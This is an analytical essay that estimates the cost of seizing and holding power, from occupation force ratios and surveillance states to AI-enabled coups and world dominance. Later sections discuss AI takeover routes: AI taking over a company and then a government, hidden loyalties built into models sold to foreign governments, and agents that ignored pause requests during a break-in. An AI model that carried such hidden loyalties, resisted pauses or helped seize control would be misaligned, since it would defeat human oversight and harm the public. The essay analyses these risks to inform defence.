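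NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in losses, according to a White House assessment cited in Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018). Nobody outside Russia knows what the operation cost, but if it cost $10 million, a generous guess, it did a thousand dollars of damage for every dollar spent. The Danish shipping company Maersk, which handled nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days. The only surviving copy of a vital part of its network records was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut happened to disconnect before the attack.

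Maersk's managers and Ukraine's government stayed in control after the 2017 NotPetya attack, and the attackers lost their own access to the computers by wiping them. Ukraine's economy still grew by more than 2 per cent that year, and the worldwide loss was about 0.01 per cent of world output, too little to show up in published growth figures. Russia used an army when it tried to take control of Ukraine in 2022.

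### When access might be enough

Cyber access can give someone a hold over people without damaging anything. An intruder who reads officials' messages could collect material for blackmail, as Montesinos did with his tapes. The intruder would still have to approach each victim, and any one of them might go to the police. Stolen information can also help a side that is already strong, as the emails taken from the Democratic Party might have done in 2016.

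A few hours' access could matter in a coup. On Singh's theory, a false announcement on every television channel and army network could win over undecided officers before anyone corrected it. This would work only if the intruder had soldiers ready to act at that moment and the real government could not reply. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, Erdoğan was able to reply using an aide's telephone.

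Hackers would come closest to taking control where machines carry out orders without human involvement. If someone hacks a payroll system, clerks can still pay people by hand, but a hacked force of military robots might obey the hacker, as in one of the routes to a coup that Forethought describes. An intruder's potential control therefore depends on how many decisions an institution's staff have handed to software and whether they can still do the work without it.

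## What governments and occupiers spent to hold power

A hacker who controlled a country's machines would still have to govern millions of people, some of whom would resist. The best figures on what that takes come from foreign occupations, because armies count their soldiers. Most domestic rulers have an easier job than occupiers because they speak the language and inherit a working state.

### Soldiers and police per thousand people

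In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, Quinlivan (1995) argued that the number of troops needed to keep order depends on the size of the population and very little on the number of rebels, because troops have to protect people wherever they live and cut off any help they might give the rebels. He therefore divided the security forces in past operations, soldiers and police together, by the number of inhabitants.

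The American constabulary that policed occupied Germany had 2.2 people per 1,000 inhabitants, about the same ratio as ordinary American police forces. India used 5.7 people per 1,000 against Sikh militants in Punjab, in a campaign that human rights groups condemned for disappearances and summary executions. Britain had about 20 per 1,000 in Malaya in 1952 and in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years. Nearly two thirds of the force in Malaya were police and special constables.

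The figure of 20 became a rule of thumb, though Quinlivan had called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive". His conclusions rested on 13 cases, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016). In *Boots on the Ground* (2006), McGrath thought 20 was too high. The successful operations he studied averaged 10.8 soldiers per 1,000 at their peak, from about 5 in occupied Japan to 21 in Kosovo. He also complained that Quinlivan counted local forces in some cases but not in others. McGrath's own average excludes local troops and police, which explains part of the disagreement.

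The best support for a high figure comes from *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010), which examined 41 campaigns against insurgents. It estimated a 50 per cent chance of success with 16 troops per 1,000 people and a 75 per cent chance with 40, so the famous 20 per 1,000 gives only slightly better than even odds. Its ratios use the population of the area where the fighting took place, whereas most researchers use the whole country's. It also counted stalemates as successes, which makes sense for an army trying not to lose, but a ruler in a stalemate does not have decisive influence.

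The table applies these ratios to a world of 8.2 billion people.

| Basis | Per 1,000 people | Needed for the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| American constabulary in Germany | 2.2 | 18 million |
| Indian forces in Punjab | 5.7 | 47 million |
| McGrath's average | 10.8 | 88 million |
| Kneece and colleagues, 50% chance | 16 | 131 million |
| Malaya and Northern Ireland | 20 | 164 million |
| Kneece and colleagues, 75% chance | 40 | 328 million |

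A force of 164 million would be six times the size of the world's armed forces, which have about 27 million members. Foreign troops also need time at home, and if each soldier gets a year between six-month tours, only a third are on duty at any time and the ruler needs nearly 500 million.

Finding enough recruits would be harder than finding the money. If each of the 164 million recruits cost as much as the average person produces, together they would cost 2 per cent of world output, a little less than governments already spend on their armed forces. These figures are for ruling by force against resistance everywhere at once. A world ruler whom most people obeyed could use existing police, and would need only about 19 million officers at the American rate of 2.3 per 1,000 people.

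### Iraq after 2003

The American-led invasion of Iraq began on 19 March 2003. After 27 days the coalition was in relative control of every major city, according to *Iraq*, a report for Congress (Bowman 2005). A few months later, the Pentagon's budget chief put the cost so far at about $48 billion, Fox News reported. That included $30 billion for moving troops to the region and building facilities before the war, as well as some of the cost of the early occupation.

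Belasco (2014) counted $814.6 billion in American funding for Iraq from 2003 to 2014 in *The Cost of Iraq, Afghanistan, and Other Global War on Terror Operations*. Her total includes aid and veterans' medical care, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but taking the country accounted for only about 6 per cent of the funding.

Before the war, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that occupying Iraq would cost $1 billion to $4 billion a month, but by the 2008 budget year the cost had reached $12 billion a month. An Army official warned in February 2003 testimony that the occupation could need several hundred thousand soldiers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq War Cost Could Soar, Pentagon Says*. Quinlivan's estimate that year, quoted by OxBlog (2003), was 500,000 foreign troops for a population of 25 million. Six months after the invasion, the United States had 149,000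 troops there, or 6 per 1,000 residents.

Kneece and colleagues note that the force in Iraq reached 20 per 1,000 residents at the peak of the American reinforcement in 2007 and 2008 only if Iraqi soldiers and police are counted. American troops numbered at most 165,000, so Iraqis supplied well over half of the force.

Despite this spending, the United States did not gain decisive influence. Belasco records that Iraq's government refused to sign an agreement exempting American soldiers from local law, and the last of them left in December 2011.

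In 2008 the United States provided $144 billion for Iraq, about 1 per cent of American output and 0.2 per cent of the world's. This was more than Iraq produced that year, and roughly $5,000 for each Iraqi. At that rate, occupying the whole world would cost about $41 trillion a year, a third of world output. A ruler who paid local wages would spend much less, which is why this figure is so far above the earlier 2 per cent.

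### Britain in India

Britain governed India with very few of its own officials. The Indian Civil Service, which held the senior posts, never had more than 1,200 members, according to Ewing, in *Administering India*. They administered nearly 300 million people, according to *Dances with wolves, rains and red tape*, a Times Higher Education review of David Gilmour's history of the service. That is about one official for every 250,000 people. At the same ratio, the whole world would have about 33,000 officials.

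These officials could be so few because Indians did most of the work. Scroll.in describes about 400 district officers who settled disputes and collected taxes, each usually responsible for more than a million people. Indian officials, clerks and local police worked under them, according to LSU Libraries. Many princes kept their thrones under British supervision, and Indian taxes paid for the whole system, including the British soldiers stationed in India.

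A count of civil servants also leaves out the army. Tharoor (2016), in *The colonial core of the steel frame*, counts about 31,000 British people in India in 1805, of whom about 22,000 served in the army and only 2,000 in the civil administration. The army also had a much larger number of Indian soldiers under British officers.

In 1857 much of the Indian army in the north rebelled, and Britain needed more than a year and tens of thousands of reinforcements to regain control. It then abolished the East India Company's rule and kept roughly one British soldier for every two Indian ones, up from about one for every five or six. When the Congress party called on the British to leave in 1942, five years before they did, the government used more than 50 battalions to put down the protests. It could do so partly because many troops were already in India for the war with Japan.

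### Germany in Denmark

Germany invaded Denmark on 9 April 1940, and the Danish government gave in within hours. In return for cooperation, Germany let it stay in place, along with the king, parliament, courts and police. Fewer than a hundred German officials supervised the government, or about one for every 40,000 Danes. Germany also kept troops in the country, mainly to guard against a British landing, and Denmark's central bank advanced the money they spent.

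Danish politicians cooperated because the German army could have crushed them and because Berlin at first demanded fairly little. Denmark held a free parliamentary election in March 1943, in which the Danish Nazi party won about 2 per cent of the vote.

The arrangement broke down that summer. Strikes and sabotage spread, and Germany demanded a ban on strikes and the death penalty for saboteurs. The government refused, and on 29 August it stopped functioning. German forces imposed martial law and disarmed the Danish army, while the navy sank most of its own ships. When German police tried to round up Denmark's Jews in October, Danes helped more than 7,000 people escape to Sweden.

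Danish civil servants kept running the ministries, so Germany still did not have to replace the whole state. But in September 1944 it arrested about 2,000 Danish policemen, whom it no longer trusted, and deported them to camps. It then had to police the country with its own men and a force of Danish collaborators.

Foreign powers could govern both India and Denmark with few of their own officials because many local people cooperated. A person who seized a state could hold it with few resources of his own if its clerks and police were willing to serve him. The small number of foreign officials in these cases is weak evidence of what he would need if they stopped cooperating.

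### East Germany and China

Rulers who cannot count on cooperation can pay people to watch for dissent. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and between 170,000 and 190,000 unofficial informers in a country of about 16.5 million. That was 5.5 employees per 1,000 inhabitants, or about 16 per 1,000 with the informers included. Even without the ordinary police and the army, the second ratio is close to those in Quinlivan's hardest cases.

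The regime also relied on more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers, whose predecessors had put down an uprising in 1953. In 1989 the soldiers stayed in their barracks. On 9 October the security forces did not stop about 70,000 people from marching in Leipzig, and larger crowds then came out elsewhere. The Berlin Wall opened within weeks. The Stasi had not shrunk, but its officers had good reason to doubt that anyone would back them if they fired. Peru's rulers likewise kept up their payments until a single tape ended their regime.

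Surveillance on this scale also did harm that did not appear in security budgets. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared East German counties with different numbers of informers. Where there were more, people trusted one another less and had lower incomes after reunification. The effect lasted for decades, so a method of holding power can reduce output without anyone at the time connecting the two.

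China spends far more money. In a 2018 analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, Adrian Zenz estimated that it spent 1.24 trillion yuan on domestic security in 2017, about 1.5 per cent of national output and more than the official defence budget. That total covers ordinary policing, courts and prisons as well as political control, so only part of it goes to keeping the Communist Party in power. China's finance ministry left the national total out of its annual budget report in 2014, and researchers have had to estimate it from other official figures.

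Such totals largely exclude informers. The political scientist Minxin Pei, in *The Sentinel State* (2024), estimates from local documents that around 1 per cent of China's people, or about 14 million, may act as informers. Many receive small rewards or nothing. He argues that the system depends more on organisation and labour than on advanced technology. The state also requires internet companies to employ censors at their own expense.

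### Why rulers must pay their supporters

A ruler relies on people to pass his orders to police and informers, and those people can desert him. Selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), describes what it takes to keep them. The *selectorate* is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support he needs to stay in office. The coalition might be a few hundred generals and party bosses in a dictatorship, while in a democracy it is close to half the voters.

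A simplified version of the theory, with cash payments only, gives the amount a ruler must pay to hold power. Suppose the coalition has *W* people and the selectorate has *S*, and that a supporter values a payment next year at a fraction *d* of the same payment this year.

1. A supporter who stays loyal gets the same payment every year.
2. A rival can offer him an equal share of the state's whole revenue for one year.
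3. After that year the rival may choose other supporters, so the deserter has only a *W*/*S* chance of being among them.
4. The ruler has to pay just enough to make staying as attractive as deserting, which takes the following share of revenue:

(1 − *d*) / (1 − *d* × *W*/*S*)

With *d* = 0.9, a ruler whose coalition is 1 per cent of the selectorate must pay out about 10 per cent of revenue. The share rises to 18 per cent for a coalition of half the selectorate and 53 per cent for one of nine tenths. A ruler can pay supporters less when they are easy to replace, because a deserter risks losing his place in the coalition for good.

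On this account, a dictator with $10 billion a year and 1,000 essential supporters out of 100,000 possible ones must give them about $1 billion, or $1 million each. Much of the money takes the form of contracts, monopolies and tolerated corruption, which public budgets seldom record as payments for loyalty.

Clarke and Stone argued in a 2008 article that the book's statistical tests did not properly separate the size of the coalition from democracy in general, and that much of the support for the theory disappeared in a better test. The arithmetic above also assumes that deserters can deliver the whole treasury to a rival. Its percentages are not measurements, but they illustrate how the amount a ruler must pay could depend on his supporters' alternatives.

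### Could AI cut the bill?

Forethought argues that loyal AI workers could replace reluctant officials and soldiers. If that is right, every cost described so far would fall, but at different times, because watching people, administering them and forcing them to obey are different jobs.

Watching is the easiest part to automate, and automating it would remove the Stasi's problem of having too few people to listen. Suppose a person speaks and writes 20,000 tokens a day, and a small model reads them for ten cents per million. Reading everything would cost about 73 cents per person a year. That comes to $12 million for a country the size of East Germany and $6 billion for the world, or about 0.005 per cent of world output. The token count and price are assumptions, and the totals leave out the microphones and the transcription.

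London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live facial-recognition cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and led to 962 arrests, with ten false alerts. Officers still had to stop and arrest the suspects the cameras picked out. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition software after unrest, and that these purchases made later protests less likely.

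There is less evidence on the use of language models in political surveillance. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned a user, apparently connected to the Chinese government, who wanted help planning a system to match travel bookings with police records and flag Uyghurs considered high-risk. The request doesn't show that anyone built the system. In February 2026 OpenAI described another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose reports were about a campaign to harass critics abroad. The reports indicated that the campaign had hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts, so it still needed a large staff.

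The measured savings in administration are small. In a British government trial published in June 2025, 20,000 civil servants given Microsoft's AI assistant said it saved them 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of a working day. Britain's Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same assistant and found no robust evidence that the time saved made its staff more productive. Both trials took place in late 2024, and models have improved much since, so 6 per cent is a poor forecast for later systems. But after the cyberattack on Britain's pensions department in November 2026, 600 extra staff on the telephones replaced the websites, and a ruler who had dismissed such people would not have had them as a backup.

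Automation may also save less on loyalty than on wages. In the selectorate example, cutting the essential supporters from 1,000 to ten leaves the total payment at about $1 billion, because a rival then needs to bribe only ten people, so each now gets $100 million. If those ten are the engineers who can change the AI's instructions, the ruler has a much smaller staff but pays almost as much. The payment falls to zero only when he needs nobody, and his power then depends on the machines obeying him. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 sometimes ignored one another's requests to pause and misunderstood what their own developer wanted.

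Most of the people in Quinlivan's ratio guard buildings, break up crowds and make arrests, and nobody has tested AI as a replacement for them. Replacing them would take large numbers of robots. If robots replaced half of the 164 million, one for one, the ruler would still need 82 million people, three times the world's current armed forces. At an assumed $20,000 each, the robots would cost $1.6 trillion, or 1.4 per cent of world output in 2025. That is about twice what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026, and economists would notice it in the investment figures.

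## Whether one captured state or laboratory is enough for the world

Garrisoning the world at the ratio Britain used in Malaya would take 164 million soldiers and police. Someone who captured one state and wanted to control the rest would therefore need a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate other countries without occupying them. Even with that advantage, they might be too cautious or scrupulous to use it, or might try and fail.

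Forethought's report on coups suggests that very rapid AI development might make one country dominant over all others, so a successful coup there could eventually give the plotters control of the world. It names the United States as the current leader and China as a possible future one. The new rulers could stop other countries from building powerful AI, develop weapons that change the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did, grow their economy faster than any other country's, or seize solar energy in space. The report doesn't estimate how likely any of these is.

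The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and its companies own most of the AI chips, so whoever captured it would start with far more resources than any conquistador had. But other countries would still have about three quarters of world output and eight of the nine nuclear arsenals.

### How long a lead would have to be

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to show that a single AI project could come to dominate the world even if AI progress was gradual and shared among many rivals. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that Christiano was right and the change would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He still put the chance at 30 per cent or more, reasoning as follows:

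1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. A single new warship, for example, could often have beaten an entire fleet of the older type.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months is worth as much as thirty years was then.
3. Leads of that length are common in technology, and a project with patient investors could keep its lead by not selling or publishing its discoveries.

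No country gained a thirty-year lead during the Industrial Revolution. Britain passed laws to keep its machines at home, but people smuggled the designs out. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy leaks far more secrets than one AI project. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and still took four years longer to build its own.

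He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), explaining that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If public research gives every project 100 new ideas a year and the leader has 300 more that it keeps secret, its rivals are three years behind. If public research speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 secrets give the leader a lead of less than four months. It now needs 3,000 secrets to regain a three-year lead, and if it adds only 100 a year, collecting the rest will take 27 years.

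Leads shrink as general progress speeds up, unless the leader is responsible for much of that progress. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still gain a decisive advantage, but he offered no calculation for the figure.

The review also narrows his disagreement with Christiano, who accepted that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a smaller body such as a company could. Kokotajlo answered that the company would not have to fight the American government, because it could take the government over through lobbying and activism, with AI's help. He usually imagined that AI systems had already taken over the company. His scenario therefore has three steps, in which AI takes over a company, the company takes over a government, and the government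 dominates the world. If each step had an even chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the chance of all three succeeding would be one in eight.

### The gap between laboratories

A short lead could become a large one if AI took over the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether this could compress years of progress into months. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Another co-author, Tom Davidson, also co-wrote Forethought's coup report, so agreement between the paper and that report is not independent confirmation.

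The calculation depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty, and fades if *r* is below 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research centre on values between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average of these estimates, and with AI doing all the research, software efficiency would double in 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

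The same figures show what could happen to two companies four months apart. When the leader first automates its research, its software is about 1.9 times as efficient as its rival's. Seventeen months later, the leader has completed nine doublings since automating, and the rival, following the same path, has completed between four and five. The leader's software is then about 24 times as efficient, although its lead is still four months. This assumes that the companies share nothing, have the same chips and meet no obstacle that slows them both.

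This result is fragile. The 90 per cent ranges for two of the three estimates of *r* extend well below 1. Chan and colleagues also warn that the estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, which may have made software research look more productive than it was. Progress may stall because there are too few chips to run experiments, and a full training run can take three months or more.

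The gap between developers is currently short. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding from May 2026 that models anyone can download were four months behind the best closed ones, up from about three months in Epoch's estimate the previous October. A four-month lead is at the bottom of Kokotajlo's range and would be decisive only if progress were 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. The closed models are also close to one another. In AISI's tests in spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the 32-step network.

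Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic limits what a plotter inside either company could do, but it would hinder someone who captured the American government much less, because both companies are under its jurisdiction. That person's rivals would be Chinese developers and anyone able to run downloadable models at scale. A government could also make its laboratories stop publishing and selling, which would remove the main sources followers learn from. A laboratory that had replaced its researchers with AI would employ few people who could leak its methods or work for a foreign power.

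### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States didn't gain control of the world while it was the only country with atomic bombs, from July 1945 to August 1949. The Manhattan Project had given it a large military lead for about $2 billion, roughly 1 per cent of one year's American output. The country also produced more than a quarter of the world's output. Its rivals still expanded during those years. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning but supplied West Berlin by air instead of forcing the roads open.

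The American nuclear arsenal was weaker than it looked. In mid-1948 it held about 50 bombs, none of them assembled, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army might still have overrun much of western Europe. Governing Soviet cities would have required soldiers, and the United States had sent most of its soldiers home.

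American leaders also had reasons not to try. They had just fought a war against conquest, and in 1946 they proposed placing atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. A plotter who had already overthrown his own government might not have such scruples, so American restraint during the monopoly is poor evidence that a ruthless leader would hold back. However, the Harmon committee's estimate is good evidence that such a leader would still have lacked the means.

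AI might be different because it could do the governing as well as the fighting. It could also shorten everyone's time to react. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which the events of the past century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. At that speed, the American nuclear monopoly would have lasted about five months. The United States would have had less time to use its lead, but the Soviet Union would also have had less time to notice and copy it. A faster pace would favour an attacker whose AI could plan and build in those months while rival governments still had to hold meetings and approve budgets.

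### Deterrence, and whether AI could break it

Nuclear weapons are now the main obstacle to conquering the world, because even a country decades behind in other technology can destroy its enemy's cities. Kokotajlo's comparison of fleets and aircraft does not account for this. A warship from 1850 was useless against one from 1880, but a nuclear missile from the 1970s would still kill a million people if it got through.

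A country that wanted to disarm a rival would have to destroy almost every weapon at once. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads that could reach the attacker, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying or intercepting each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that no warhead gets through is 13 per cent, and on average two get through. If the attacker's success rate is 99.9 per cent, the chance that none gets through rises to 82 per cent, which leaves almost one chance in five of losing at least one city. Submarines at sea make even a 99 per cent success rate very hard to reach.

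An attack on the system that carries launch orders could disable every weapon with a single success. Better sensors might also reveal submarines and mobile launchers that are now hidden. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered such possibilities in an August 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and doubted that AI would overcome the physical obstacles. Rivals can build decoys, add warheads or delegate authority to fire, but these responses are dangerous because a government that fears losing its arsenal may be quicker to use it.

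Chan and colleagues are more worried. They argue that the checks between states, between companies and between branches of government work only while no actor can vastly out-think and outperform the others. They say a state that went through an intelligence explosion might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They do not work through how the leading state would disarm a nuclear power.

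They also give reasons why the checks might survive. AI could become superhuman in a few areas, such as hacking or mathematics, long before it was superhuman in general, which would give other countries time to adapt. New weapons need physical experiments, materials and supply chains that AI may not speed up much. Technology could spread to rivals. Advances in areas that favor defenders could make the world more stable.

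The prospect of a decisive lead is dangerous even if nobody gains one, because rivals may attack first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed using this danger as a deterrent. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, any state that raced for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, escalate to open cyberattacks on power supplies, and end with missile strikes on data centres. The three advised governments to make these steps clear in advance and build data centres away from cities.

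Under the proposal, a lead could be very valuable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, summarises the military concern as "superweapons" such as advanced drone swarms, new electromagnetic weapons and decisive cyberattacks. He also raises an economic concern. If AI can do most work, the amount of computation a country has available to run it would matter about as much as the size of its workforce does today.

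Critics, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, questioned whether the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A government can see a missile launch, but AI progress may come from better software on chips already running, which no satellite would detect. MAIM also requires a state to strike first, on an uncertain judgement about what its rival is about to achieve, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. The target might have copied its model to other sites, and might treat a strike on its territory as the start of a war.

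If the threat is credible, it restrains a coup leader who openly races ahead. It does much less against someone who has quietly gained control of a laboratory, because rivals would see the same buildings and training runs as before and might not know there was a new ruler to deter.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing faster than the others. Suppose the leader has 25 per cent of world output and grows 30 per cent a year, while the rest of the world grows 3 per cent.

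| Year | Leader's share of world output | World growth in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | – |
| 1 | 30% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 35% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 40% | 12.4% |
| 4 | 46% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 52% | 15.4% |

The leader reaches half of world output after 4.7 years. In general, if its output is *s* times everyone else's at the start and it grows at rate *g* while the rest grow at rate *h*, the time until the two are equal is:

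ln(1/*s*) / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*))

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *s* is one third. Half of world output is far from total dominance. At the same rates, the leader needs about 14 years to reach 90 per cent and more than 24 to reach 99 per cent.

This would be visible, because world growth would triple in the first year and national accounts would show where the increase came from. To stay hidden, the leader would have to add less than 0.1 of a percentage point to world growth, the smallest change that the IMF's published forecast can show. A country with a quarter of world output could then grow only 0.4 points faster than the rest, and would need about 280 years to reach half. A takeover of the world through growth therefore cannot leave gross world product unchanged, though it could begin with a quiet seizure of one state and stay hidden until the growth began.

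Growth rates may not stay constant. In Forethought's analysis of whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson supposes that AI and robots can do all work, so that a larger economy builds more workers and therefore grows faster. If growth is proportional to size, output follows the curve

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant. An economy with three times the output begins by growing three times as fast, so the gap widens without limit until the economies run into physical constraints. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

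If the other countries trade with one another, however, they act as a single economy with 75 per cent of world output, and by the same argument they outgrow the country with 25 per cent. The leader has to pass 50 per cent before it can pull away alone. Davidson thinks it plausible that the United States would do so. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar gain would put the United States at about 70 per cent. (The gain has to apply to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, since a 25 per cent share cannot itself rise eightfold.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

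No country makes everything it needs. If the leading country suddenly cut off trade, its output might temporarily fall to a third of its previous level, because it would have to recreate foreign products such as the machines that print chips. Davidson thinks a country that expected its economy to double every year might accept this loss, or might separate from its partners gradually.

He is much less sure about copying. Followers can adopt inventions without paying to develop them, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He also expects AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and the next generation of robots would start out in Germany. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated effort that made Americans poorer in the short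 run.

A coup could supply that coordination. Davidson suggests that a small group which had seized the government and replaced officials with obedient AI could forbid the sales that spread technology. This is the best argument that capturing one state makes capturing the world easier, because merchants and voters could no longer undermine the attempt. But a visible coup would give foreign suppliers a reason to stop selling the new rulers the parts they need. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, and foreign governments often respond to coups with sanctions.

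Davidson considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could gain decisive influence over the world. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines. Everyone else owns about $400 trillion of it. If the company started with $1 trillion and its machines could build copies of themselves, doubling its capital every month would bring it to $512 trillion in nine months. Davidson estimated that capital would double about once a year soon after AI matched human abilities, in which case the process would take nearly nine years. He later judged faster doubling more plausible if AI research had already accelerated sharply. At either speed, the government would have strong reasons to intervene and could not fail to notice factories worth hundreds of trillions of dollars.

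### Reaching other states without conquering them

European powers took over much of the world while competing with one another, but none of them ever controlled all of it. Someone who held one state or laboratory might instead try to gain influence inside the others. Chan and colleagues mention that people with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. Such persuasion could also target decision-makers in other countries.

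The spread of technology protects other countries against a leader who wants to outgrow them, but it could also help one captured company gain influence over them. Suppose a company builds a hidden loyalty to a plotter into its models, as in Forethought's coup scenario, and thirty governments use those models to draft laws, screen officials and run networks. Each sale would then extend the plotter's influence at foreign taxpayers' expense. Output would rise if the models were useful, and trade figures would not distinguish these sales from any others.

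The hidden loyalty would have to go undetected in every country, since discovery in one would warn the others, much as a single tape exposed Montesinos. Countries that bought from several developers, or ran models they had trained themselves, would be partly protected. Governments are likely to be most careful about foreign software in their armies and nuclear forces, where a plotter would most need the hidden loyalty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within and between them. This would let other governments build and check their own systems, but it would protect them less if they all ran copies of the same compromised model.
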